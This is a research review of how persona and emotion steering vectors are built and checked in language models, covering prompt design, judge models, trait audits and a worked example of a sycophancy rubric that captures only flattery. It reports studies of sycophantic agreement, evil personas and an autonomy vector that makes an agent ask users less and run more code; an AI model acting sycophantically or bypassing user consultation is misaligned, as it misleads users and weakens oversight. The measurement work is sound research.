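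The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, for which they used three facets from the ELEPHANT benchmark: validating someone's emotions, being indirect about a problem, and accepting a doubtful premise. In one of their questions, a friend asks Alex whether a new business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. This gives Alex a premise to accept, but the friend isn't upset, so there is little emotion to validate. Emotional validation was rare in the answers. A question about a friend who had just lost a job might have drawn out more of it and produced a somewhat different sycophancy vector.

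The prompts don't fully determine which motives a model expresses. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave the same prompts to successive pretraining checkpoints of each model, sadism became more common in both as pretraining progressed. In OLMo-3, the description vector produced more threatened egotism than the other two vectors, even though that motive was rare in the answers used to compute it.

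### Trait words and fictional characters

Prompts can also fail at an earlier stage, when the target model doesn't adopt the role it is given. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of role-play prompt on Qwen2.5-7B. The first gives only the trait word, the second names a fictional character who has the trait, and the third does both, for example by telling the model that it is Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning.

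They collected 150 answers for each pole of several hundred scales, such as joyful–miserable. They kept only answers that the judge placed clearly at the intended end (below 30 or above 70 out of 100), and required at least ten for each pole.

| Prompt | Usable scales, out of 402 | Agreement with human trait structure |
|---|---|---|
| Trait word only | 255 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 | 0.707 |
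| Character and trait word | 385 | 0.775 |

The trait word alone did worst on scales with a harmful end. On 18 of these 54 scales, it produced too few strong answers for the harmful end, while the character and trait together produced enough on all 54.

The last column gives a correlation for the 220 scales that worked with all three prompts. For each of the 24,090 pairs of scales, Geng and colleagues measured how similar the two vectors were and how closely the two traits went together in volunteers' ratings of fictional characters, then correlated the two measures. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the traits produced a correlation as high as the lowest of the three. So a bare word recovers much of the pattern in the human ratings, and adding a character recovers more.

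However, the character prompts have an advantage in this test, because Geng and colleagues used the same ratings to evaluate the vectors and to choose the characters, taking the five rated highest and the five rated lowest on each scale. Suppose volunteers rated a villain as cruel, cold and vengeful. A model that plays him to show cruelty will probably also act cold and vengeful, which would make the vectors for the three traits more alike, just as their ratings are. Some of the rise from 0.635 to 0.775 may come from this overlap. The trait-only prompt is also barer than the instructions that generator models usually write, so 0.635 may underrate the standard method.

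The choice of character also affects the direction. When Geng and colleagues made separate vectors for one trait from different pairs of high-rated and low-rated characters, the vectors had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. (For these vectors, correlation and cosine are practically the same.) The trait therefore accounts for much of each vector, but the vector still depends considerably on the characters chosen. Averaging over five pairs reduces that dependence, though it can't remove differences unrelated to the trait that all five pairs share.

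### Screening the scenarios

Geng and colleagues were stricter than most about the questions too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten short scenarios for each scale under four main rules:

- People at opposite ends of the scale must act differently because they have different priorities, even though they understand the situation in the same way.
- The trait in question must be the main reason for the difference. This would exclude the questions about planning that brought conscientiousness into Kocielnik and colleagues' vector for risk-taking.
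- The scenario must not name the trait or hint at it. Even an opening such as "You notice that..." is out, because it presupposes a certain kind of person.
- Neither response may be the easier one, whether because it is more ethical, looks more competent or is what most people would do.

GPT-4.1-mini checked each scenario. If one failed, Gemini tried again with more randomness, for up to three rounds. The researchers dropped any scenario that still failed.

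The wallet question breaks the last rule, since returning the money is plainly more ethical. Any scenario for evil would probably break it too. A lopsided question makes the target model more likely to answer decently under both prompts, which shrinks the difference the vector is supposed to capture. In practice the rule was not absolute, because the screening had flagged all 54 scales with a harmful end for an ethical imbalance.

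A screen can also use steering instead of a reader's judgement. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), prompts must likewise give a behaviour a chance to surface without naming it, but they must also pass two numerical tests. Steering towards the behaviour must change that behaviour's score, and the change must be at least 1.5 times the largest effect that steering towards one behaviour has on another's score. The second test catches prompts on which several behaviours change together, which a reader might miss. However, because these prompts are chosen for responding to steering, they are weak evidence that steering works elsewhere.

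### Stories that never name the emotion

System prompts make the target model act a part. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, instead had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They requested twelve one-paragraph stories for each combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all. One topic is finding a wallet full of cash, so the set includes stories about finders who feel guilty and finders who feel greedy.

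They then recorded Claude's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}.$$

The researchers compared each emotion with the average over all the emotions, much as Lu and colleagues compared each role with the average role, so no one has to write an opposite for each emotion. The wallet appears in stories for every emotion, so it largely cancels out. To remove other unwanted content, the researchers recorded activations on emotionless dialogues, found the main directions that together accounted for half the variation, and removed those directions from every vector. Their main findings held without this correction.

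A story vector also responds to an emotion wherever it matters in the text, because it comes from stories about characters other than the model. When users wrote about a loss or a threat, the readings for "sad" and "afraid" rose before Claude began its reply. A persona vector instead comes from answers that the model gives in character, so it is the more natural choice for studying how the model itself behaves.

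The instructions for the stories forbid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the writer has to convey fear, for example, through actions, bodily sensations, speech, thoughts and circumstances. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reused the method to study real and simulated court witnesses, explains that the ban was meant to make the vector reflect behaviour and context, not repetition of the label. If every story about fear contained "afraid" and the other stories did not, the activations for that word would remain after the subtraction. The vector might then detect the word and miss a frightened person who never uses it.

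Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that their vectors capture more than vocabulary. The vector for "desperate" makes Claude more likely to write "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". The stories used to build the vector were supposed to avoid the word "desperate", so the link probably comes from what Claude had already learned about desperation. They also wrote a message in which a user reports taking a painkiller, and when they changed only the dose, the emotion readings changed too.

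Vetticaden and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, then extracted the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the stories. Only Opus received the instruction naming the emotion, so no trace of that instruction could remain in Llama's activations, as may happen with system prompts. On new stories, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th for random guessing. The vectors clearly carry information about the emotions but often fail to distinguish between them.

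Banning a word doesn't remove the other patterns a generator repeats. In Sofroniew and colleagues' published sample stories, characters wipe their hands on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories, one "guilty" story and one "desperate" story. If a gesture is more common in one emotion's stories than in the rest, it stays in that emotion's vector, as the banned word would have. New stories from the same generator are likely to contain the same gesture, so a test like Vetticaden and colleagues' can't expose the problem, but testing on text from other sources can. Sofroniew and colleagues also ran their vectors over large collections of other documents, and the strongest readings were on passages that showed the matching emotion.

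## For which traits does the pipeline fail, and what do researchers do then?

The pipeline doesn't produce a usable vector for every trait. The target model may refuse to act out the trait, or may already show it so strongly that steering can't strengthen it. Sometimes every step works, but the vector still barely changes what the model writes. Most papers cover too few traits to show how often these failures happen, so Zeng and colleagues ran the pipeline on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

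### An audit of 53 traits

The traits come from four settings. Seventeen describe how a clinician might treat a patient, such as empathy or over-pathologizing (reading ordinary distress as a disorder). Nineteen are generic, including evil, sycophancy, sarcasm and the Big Five. Eight concern teaching young children, and nine concern agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with some independence. The questions fit the setting. For example, one question that tests patience comes from a confused child who asks whether 30 is bigger than 13.

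Two numbers determine how Zeng and colleagues classify a trait $t$. The baseline $B_t$ is the average trait-expression score without steering. The gain $\Delta_t$ is the change in that score at the highest coefficient they tried, 2.5, averaged over the set $L_t$ of layers they tested:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|L_t|}\sum_{\ell \in L_t}\bigl(s_{t,\ell,2.5} - s_{t,\ell,0}\bigr),$$

where $s_{t,\ell,c}$ is the average score when they steer at layer $\ell$ with coefficient $c$.

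- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
- It is steerable if its baseline is below 70, its gain is at least 10, and its score tends to rise with the coefficient at one layer or more.
- It is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the procedure can't produce a usable contrast at all.

These cutoffs are rough. Moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changes up to ten labels per model. A trait with a high baseline and a gain above 10 fits none of the definitions, as with "optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, which has a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3. Averaging over layers also makes some vectors look weaker than they are. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards "solitary" with a coefficient of 1, the score rose by 15.1 points at the best of five layers but by only 6.2 on average.

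The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

| Setting | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The generic row for gpt-oss-20b adds up to 18 because it omits evil, for which the model produced no positive examples. If evil counts as intractable, seven of the 106 combinations of trait and model are intractable. Many more fail for someone who wants to make a trait stronger, which would work for only 28 of the 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others are natural.

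The two models differ most on the generic traits. Most of these start low in Qwen3-8B and rise with steering, while in gpt-oss-20b more of them are either present from the start or hard to change with steering, especially the personality traits. Zeng and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b's later training made it favor some dispositions and resist others more firmly. But the models come from different companies and differ in size, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

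Testing whether the pipeline works takes about 10 hours per trait, so testing all 53 traits in Qwen3-8B takes roughly 500 hours, or three weeks on a single processor. To save time, Zeng and colleagues propose first scoring the unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions and skipping the full test for any trait that already reaches 70. This shortcut gave the same label as the full test for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of that agreement is automatic because the unsteered score is also part of the labels' definition. The shortcut can save time on traits that have little room to rise, but it can't predict whether vectors for the remaining traits will work.

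### Refusals

The prompts in this audit first tell the target model what kind of assistant it is, in this case an evil one, and then give a longer instruction. gpt-oss-20b refuses to write anything in that role. This leaves no answers that show the trait, so the formula for the vector has nothing to average on one side. Qwen3-8B, however, yielded a vector for evil that raised its score, so whether a description works depends on the model as well as the wording.

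A refusal doesn't have to be total to cause trouble. If a model plays the villain in only a few of a thousand attempts, those few answers determine half of the vector. Researchers therefore set a minimum, such as the ten strong answers per pole that Geng and colleagues required and that bare trait words often failed to produce for harmful traits. Lu and colleagues discard refusals along with answers that ignore the role. At two vectors per role, their 275 roles could have produced 550, but only 377 to 463 survived, depending on the model. (Not all the missing ones are refusals, because a model that always plays a role fully leaves no partial performances to average.)

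Persona vectors can also capture refusal. If the evil answers go along with a dubious request and the harmless ones decline it, the difference between their averages will contain willingness to comply as well as malice. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) supports the general concern that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. It tests a technique that adds persona vectors during further training to keep a model from acquiring a trait. The side effects mostly made the models safer, but sycophancy in a Llama model was an exception.

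### Traits that are already at the ceiling

A trait's score can also fail to rise because it is already near the maximum. The full scores for Feng and colleagues' ten Big Five vectors in Qwen2.5-7B include several such cases.

| Trait | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
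| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The pipeline works best for carelessness. The unsteered model almost never sounds careless, but steering with a coefficient of 2 raises its carelessness score to 96.2. The dependability score, by contrast, stays near 93 at coefficients of 0, 1 and 2.

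Subtracting the dependability vector lowers the dependability score from 93.5 to 68.9, and subtracting the calm vector lowers the calm score from 96.1 to 54.8. Both vectors affect the model, but only in the direction where the score still has room to change. Zeng and colleagues tried only positive coefficients, so many of their natural traits may have vectors that would weaken the trait or help to monitor it.

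Their definition of "natural" also sets no lower limit on the gain, so it includes traits that steering made weaker. When they steered gpt-oss-20b towards humour, its humour score fell by 27.4 points on average. Their sample question for that trait is "Tell me a joke." Almost any model would answer with a joke, so the baseline score is high and steering can do little except lower it. Here, the baseline depends on the question at least as much as on the model's character.

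The agentic questions may have a similar weakness. In one of them, a fellow agent has stopped work because the user's instructions were ambiguous, the deadline is close, and the model must say how it would proceed. A model trained to be helpful will probably describe something resourceful, whatever it would do with real tools. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) measured tool use instead. Steering with a vector for autonomy reduced the share of tool calls that were questions to the user from 78% to 5% and raised the share that ran code from zero to 48%.

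So an agentic trait can have plenty of room to change when the test records actions. The comparison isn't exact, because this was a different model and the vectors came from trained probes, not from subtracting averages. The vectors were also unspecific, since all five, including one for deference, mainly made the model act more and ask less. Still, the comparison suggests that the result of nine natural traits out of nine was partly due to the questions.

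### A psychologist's view of the defaults

The natural traits are mostly ones that people would want in an assistant. Zeng and colleagues checked this for the clinician setting by asking a board-certified psychologist, who did not know the results, which of the 17 traits were desirable. The psychologist marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. The same six traits were natural in both models, and all six were among the desirable seven:

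- empathy
- noticing strain in the relationship with a patient
- staying steady when a patient is in distress
- owning up to mistakes
- admitting uncertainty
- trustworthiness

The psychologist's ratings matched the models' default behaviour on 16 of the 17 traits. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. The exception was "exploratory stance", a preference for open-ended questions and shared sense-making, which was steerable and which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

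This is unlikely to be luck, since six traits drawn at random would all be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 draws. But the wording of the traits makes the match easier to achieve. Several trait names already imply a judgement, such as "excessive validation" and "boundary-violating", and the description of premature reassurance warns that it risks minimising distress. When discussing the literature, Zeng and colleagues also list exactly the six natural traits as desirable norms, separate from two neutral stances and nine failings. It would have been surprising if a psychologist had disagreed with most of that list.

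The result confirms that, by default, both models avoid behaviour that a professional would call a fault. It is weaker evidence that they have good clinical judgement, partly because it rests on one person's ratings and on answers to single questions.

The same pattern helps predict where steering will work. Hyperbole had the largest gain in both models, at 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness, hallucination and rigid adherence to a checklist were also near the top for Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy and excessive validation were near the top for gpt-oss-20b. Developers would more often want to detect or suppress these traits than add them, so the pipeline's limits may matter less for monitoring than for designing a pleasant character.

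### Vectors that barely move the model

Self-interest is the hardest case in Feng and colleagues' table. Its score could rise a lot, but it rises little even at a coefficient of 2. Feng and colleagues think this is because safety training actively prevents antisocial traits from appearing.

This may not be the whole explanation. The self-interest score was still rising, and it gained more from the second unit of steering than from the first. Nervousness followed a similar pattern before it jumped from 45.6 to 96.8, so self-interest might also have risen further with stronger steering. A coefficient of 2 also may not have steered every trait equally strongly. If the model played a selfish character only weakly, the two sets of answers would have been similar and the vector short.

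The description is also mild. It covers people who are competitive, sceptical and direct, who put their own goals first, and who value independence over conformity. Developers have little reason to train models against most of these traits for safety. A model's answers may score 7.7 because the questions give it few opportunities to be competitive or sceptical, or because the rubric is based on nastier behaviour than the description.

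Two other results from the same paper point in this direction. In the PersonalityBench test, the low end of agreeableness is labeled "antagonistic" instead of "self-interested". Feng and colleagues' vector and a prompt with a single adjective both scored 4.75 out of 5 in LLaMA-3-8B, so one word was enough to produce a trait that supposedly resists activation. The two tests differ in target model, questions, judge and label, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

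The other result comes from a check in which three experts rated 200 steered answers from 1 to 5, with 20 answers per trait spread evenly over the four coefficients in the table above. The experts gave self-interest an average of 2.38 and carelessness 2.22. On the 100-point scale, the averages over the same coefficients are 11.5 for self-interest and 45.9 for carelessness. The experts judged answers to scenarios adapted from a standard personality questionnaire, while the 100-point scores came from questions that the generator model had written. Self-interest looks far more resistant than carelessness on the generated questions, but slightly less resistant on the questionnaire scenarios. A low score after steering therefore depends on the test as well as the trait and the model, and doesn't prove that the model resists the trait.

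Vectors also fail for traits that no safety training would discourage. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied the pipeline to 36 features of writing style in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score in a small trial while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Some vectors still produced little of the intended style, more often in Llama, and some made the text incoherent, more often in Qwen.

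Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and both formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective in both. Subbiah and colleagues point out that the weaker traits affect some parts of a text more than others, as rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Because averaging and steering both treat every token alike, the method works better for a tone that runs through the whole text than for a device that belongs in particular places.

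These rankings also depend on the test. When the researchers tested the vectors on writing emails and summaries, with a different judge, tweet style did much better in both models, while second-person narration and the use of headers did worse. This may be because emails and summaries are more like tweets than answers about the health benefits of exercise are.

Sometimes the pipeline fails because of the subtraction step. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on persona traits, with the strength set so that the text stayed equally coherent. Vectors computed as a difference between averages reached a mean trait score of 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 46.1 in Llama-3.2-3B. A single trained vector scored up to 89.0 and 79.3 in the two Llama models, but was no better in Qwen. A researcher who tried only subtraction on a Llama model might give up on traits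 that another method could produce.

### Rewording, replacing and dropping

When a trait fails, researchers can change the wording. Since gpt-oss-20b refuses when "evil" appears in the prompt, they could try a different word or describe particular conduct. "Ruthless" might avoid the refusal, but a ruthless negotiator need not wish anyone harm. Moving further from the original wording makes the model more likely to comply but makes it less clear that the vector still represents evil, so researchers have to decide how much of the meaning to give up.

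Geng and colleagues got the harmful scales they tested to work just by naming fictional characters, but a person still had to choose where the characters came from. Researchers can also take the vector from another version of the model, such as a fine-tuned variant or an early training checkpoint, but they must then judge whether the trait means the same thing in both.

The simplest remedy is to drop the trait. Geng and colleagues started with 414 scales, dropped 12 that had too few valid scenarios, and dropped another 17 because the model gave too few strong answers even with the characters. This is a sensible way to avoid noisy vectors, but researchers choose the minimum of ten answers, and that choice affects which traits a study can draw conclusions about. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, the average gain of 11.3 points for generic traits in gpt-oss-20b covers only the traits the model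 acted out. It leaves out evil, the one trait for which the model refused to provide any examples.

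## How is a vector checked, and can one model mark another's work?

Researchers usually decide that a persona vector works when steering with it raises the trait-expression score. The judge model assigns that score using a rubric written by the same generator model that wrote the prompts used to create the vector. The judge also used this rubric earlier to choose which answers went into the averages. A mistaken definition of the trait could therefore affect every step without lowering the score.

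Feng and colleagues publish the prompts and rubric their generator wrote for "consistent", the low pole of openness. One positive prompt instructs the target model to prioritise traditional and established methods, and its negative counterpart instructs it to prioritise innovative and novel ones. The rubric defines consistent behaviour in almost the same words as the positive prompt: preferring conventional approaches, sticking to established methods and valuing routine. That definition is reasonable for the Big Five, but in everyday English a consistent person is also someone who gives the same answer from one day to the next. A model that always recommended established methods but contradicted itself between conversations would score high on this rubric.

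Using models from different companies makes the check less circular. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write their prompts and chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to filter the answers, so that one provider's biases wouldn't affect both steps. This isn't enough, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation in which models wrote the questions and answers and did the scoring. A panel of judges from several providers can expose one provider's quirks, but language models as a class might still agree on something that people would reject.

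So researchers need to find out separately whether judges agree with each other, whether they agree with people, and whether either kind of agreement shows that the vector captures the trait.

### Judges compared with other judges

Feng and colleagues gave the same steered answers to three judges from different companies. The answers covered all ten of their Big Five traits at four steering coefficients. These are three of the forty combinations:

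| Trait and coefficient | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive, −1 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Careless, 1 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Self-interested, 2 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 20.5 |

The widest of the forty gaps is 3.4 points, in the top row. Each figure is an average over many answers, so the judges may disagree more about single answers than the table shows. Still, the main results are unlikely to depend on how one particular judge scores.

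Feng and colleagues treat the agreement on self-interest as evidence that the model resists the trait. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the scores were low because GPT-4.1-mini was an unusually strict judge. However, all three judges followed the same rubric, so if it describes something nastier than the trait description does, all three would give low scores even to responses that showed the trait as described.

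Zeng and colleagues needed a cheap judge for their audit of 53 traits and used gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the two models they were auditing. To check its scoring on another model's answers, they steered a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had both gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the answers. They describe the two judges' score curves across layers and coefficients as qualitatively similar, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of agreement.

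A judge that is a few points too harsh on everything would do little harm to the audit, because the error would cancel when the gain from steering is calculated, and moving the baseline cutoff by five points changed none of the labels. A judge that favours its own style of answer is more worrying, because it could make gpt-oss-20b's good traits look natural. The check can't rule this out, since it used another model's answers and covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, while the natural traits are mostly ones like empathy and resourcefulness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would take an independent judge.

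### Judges compared with people

The most favourable evidence for the model judges comes from Feng and colleagues, who had three experts rate 200 steered answers. The experts had doctorates in AI and sociology and knew personality psychology. They didn't see the steering coefficients or each other's ratings. GPT-4.1-mini's and Claude's ratings each had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts' mean. The overall average rating was 3.28 out of 5 for each model and 3.29 for the experts.

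The answers ranged from suppressed to strongly steered, which makes such a high correlation easier to reach. GPT-4.1-mini's lowest correlations were 0.88 for dependable and 0.89 for self-interested, the two traits whose scores steering changed least. Even these are high, so the range of answers can't fully explain the correlations.

A bigger limitation is that the experts didn't use the generated rubrics. They and the models used a general five-point scale that names the trait but doesn't define it. The study therefore shows that GPT-4.1-mini applies words like "careless" much as the experts do, but not that the experts would accept the definitions Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote.

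The difference matters for self-interest and carelessness, which came out in opposite orders on the two tests. On the five-point scale, GPT-4.1-mini scored self-interest slightly higher than carelessness, at 2.35 against 2.15, and the experts' scores were in the same order. The order reversed when the questions and rubric were replaced, but using people instead of the model barely changed the result.

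In a harder test, Geng and colleagues drew 100 answers from ten randomly chosen scales, making sure that each scale included at least one answer that the judge had placed at the wrong end. Four annotators, who were colleagues or acquaintances of the authors, saw only the scenario, the answer and the two pole words. They labelled each answer with one of the poles or "hard to tell". Pairs of annotators agreed on 76% of the answers on average, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 73%.

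The judge was therefore about as good as one more person, although the people disagreed about a quarter of the time. The 73% agreement and the 0.91 correlation are closer than they look, because a correlation can be high if the judge puts answers in the right order, whereas Geng and colleagues required the same choice out of three.

They also measured how well the judge works as a filter, taking the annotators' most common choice as correct:

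- **Recall was 0.82.** When people saw the intended pole in an answer, the filter kept the answer 82% of the time.
- **Precision was 0.79.** Of the answers that the filter kept, people saw the intended pole in 79%, found 15% ambiguous and saw the opposite pole in 6%.
- **The false positive rate was 0.37.** When people didn't see the intended pole, the filter still kept the answer 37% of the time.

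Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that two people each agreed with the judge 91% of the time, but on an easier task. Each person compared pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70, so guessing would have given 50% agreement. This shows that people usually agree with the judge about answers with extreme scores, but it provides little evidence about answers scored near 50, where the filter separates those it keeps from those it discards.

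(The psychologist in Zeng and colleagues' audit rated the traits themselves and not any answers, so those ratings don't test the judge.)

### What a judge's mistakes do to a vector

An imperfect filter need not ruin a vector. Let $d$ be the difference in activations between a typical answer at the positive pole and a typical answer at the negative pole. Suppose that 79% of the answers kept for each pole really belong there, 15% lie halfway between the poles and 6% belong at the other end. The ambiguous answers contribute nothing to the difference and the reversed ones count against it, so

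$$v = (0.79 - 0.06)\,d = 0.73\,d.$$

The vector is 27% shorter but points the same way, and a larger steering coefficient makes up for the lost length. The direction stays the same only if the judge's mistakes have nothing else in common. For example, a judge that misses polite malice would turn the vector towards curtness, no matter how many answers the researchers collected.

Geng and colleagues tested how much the cutoff matters by keeping only answers scored below 10 or above 90, instead of below 30 or above 70. On the 112 scales that still had enough answers, the pattern of similarities between the vectors had a correlation of 0.98 with the original pattern, so borderline answers were evidently not distorting it much. But the researchers had saved activations only for answers that passed the original filter, so they couldn't test whether the judge had wrongly thrown out a whole kind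 of answer.

### Controls and graded prompts

Another worry is that any push of the same size might raise the score. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3 with two kinds of substitute vector, for four traits and at five points in pretraining. One was a random direction. The other was built from the same answers as the real vector, but with their positive and negative labels randomly shuffled. Both substitutes had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. The effect therefore depends on which answers carry which label. Zeng and colleagues ran no such controls, so some of their smaller gains could be general side effects of steering.

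The graded prompts that Karny and colleagues used to choose a layer also serve as a check on the vector, one that needs no steering and no judge. If $s_i$ is the vector's reading for prompt $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the value on the line fitted to the requested levels and $\bar{s}$ is the average reading, the quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}.$$

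A value of 1 means the readings follow the requested levels exactly, and 0 means the line predicts the readings no better than their average does. Hallucination had the lowest value of the eight traits.

A high value shows that the vector puts Haiku's prompts in the intended order, which a meaningless vector would be unlikely to do. But Haiku also wrote the prompts that produced the vector. If its prompts express empathy through comforting phrases, level 1 prompts will contain few of them and level 5 prompts many, and the vector will reflect that difference. The instructions also didn't forbid the trait word, so part of the fit could come from phrases like "slightly empathetic" and "extremely empathetic". The values are probably a little too high as well, because the researchers chose the layer with the best average fit.

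Low values are hard to interpret too. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is difficult to elicit reliably and that safety training may have interfered. It's also unclear what a prompt for hallucination at level 3 out of 5 should contain, so the problem may be the graded prompts rather than the vector.

This matters because Karny and colleagues then used the readings as the correct answers in a study of 80 people. Each participant designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits before talking to it. Comparing these predictions with the vector readings, the researchers concluded that participants had misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits they could analyse. Some participants were probably wrong about their chatbots, but in some disagreements the vector reading might be wrong instead. Finding out which was wrong would require an independent assessment of what the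 chatbots wrote.

### A rubric that defines sycophancy as flattery

A wrong definition can pass all of these checks. Suppose a generator's rubric defines sycophancy as excessive praise of the user. The generator writes positive prompts that instruct the target model to admire the user's ideas, and negative prompts that instruct it to use a plain, measured tone. A user then writes, "My savings earn 5% a year, so they'll double in five years. What car should I plan to buy?" The premise is false, because doubling at that rate takes about 14 years.

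Suppose also that the residual stream has only two numbers, one that rises with praise and one that rises with acceptance of false premises. The target model lets some false premises pass whichever prompt it receives, so the averages might be (8, 3) for flattering answers and (1, 3) for plain ones. The vector is

$$v = (8, 3) - (1, 3) = (7, 0),$$

which contains praise and nothing else. The table shows four possible answers, with invented scores.

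| Answer | Activations | Judge's score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant planning! But doubling will take about 14 years." | (8, 0) | 85 | 8 |
| "Brilliant planning! With twice the money, consider a new estate car." | (8, 9) | 85 | 8 |
| "With twice the money, consider a new estate car." | (1, 9) | 5 | 1 |
| "Doubling will take about 14 years, so consider something cheaper." | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 |

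Judges from three companies would all give these scores, and so would people using the same rubric. Steering with the vector would raise the score, while steering with one built from shuffled labels would not. If the generator wrote prompts asking for five increasing levels of flattery, the readings would rise with the level. Yet the third answer, which without mentioning the problem helps the user plan around money that won't exist, gets the same score and reading as the honest fourth answer. A developer who subtracted this vector to make the model more honest would get fewer compliments but just as many uncorrected mistakes. A test outside the rubric, such as counting how often the model corrects a false premise, would reveal the problem.

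*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from flattering the user, and concludes that sycophancy is not a single behaviour. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also points out that a model can do either without the other. Not all published definitions make the mistake in this example. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, which covers the third answer but not the first.

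Defining sycophancy as agreement is also a problem, because a model agrees with users who are right too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested agreement with both correct and false statements, and found that a vector computed as a difference between averages had captured agreement in general. Steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts, by 30% when the prompts were neutral and by 3% when they used the casual style the vector was derived from. A judge given only cases where the user was wrong would have counted every drop in agreement as an improvement.

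### A caricature that everyone recognises

The human studies are good evidence against the concern that a judge interprets a trait unusually. If GPT-4.1-mini had misinterpreted "outgoing", its ratings would have differed from the experts' ratings, and they didn't. The studies are much weaker evidence against the concern that models and people share a stereotype. When a steered model writes like a pantomime villain, the judge and the annotators will all call the answer evil. Their agreement shows that the answer is recognisably evil, but not that the vector covers other kinds of evil.

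This is hard to avoid in these studies because raters see only answers the pipeline has produced, so they can't disagree about a form of the trait that never appears. Asking them to rate without a rubric would help only if they noticed the less obvious forms, and for sycophancy they might not. *Sycophantic Praise* cites a finding that experts disagreed about whether many behaviours were sycophantic, but recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic more consistently than most of the others. Experts might therefore accept the flattery rubric too.

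A small check by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggests that the less theatrical forms of evil are also harder for models to recognise. They compared GPT-4.1's labels for the four roots of evil with a human's. GPT-4.1 identified all six answers the human had labelled as sadism, but missed four of the thirteen labelled as instrumental evil and three of the seven labelled as idealism. The samples are too small to give reliable rates.

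Stereotypes can also tie one trait to another. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for calm and dependable, and 0.64 between those for outgoing and careless. They attribute such links to cultural stereotypes in the model's training text and don't regard them as flaws in the vectors. That's fair if the aim is to learn what the model associates with a word, but the link between outgoing and careless is a defect for a developer who wants an outgoing assistant that still checks its facts. Raters who share the stereotype may not notice the link when they score only how outgoing an answer is.

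Scoring the answers for a second trait can expose some of this. Feng and colleagues steered with the vector for nervous, which has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the one for careless, and scored the answers for both traits. At a coefficient of 2, the nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. Researchers have to suspect a link between two traits before they can test for it this way.

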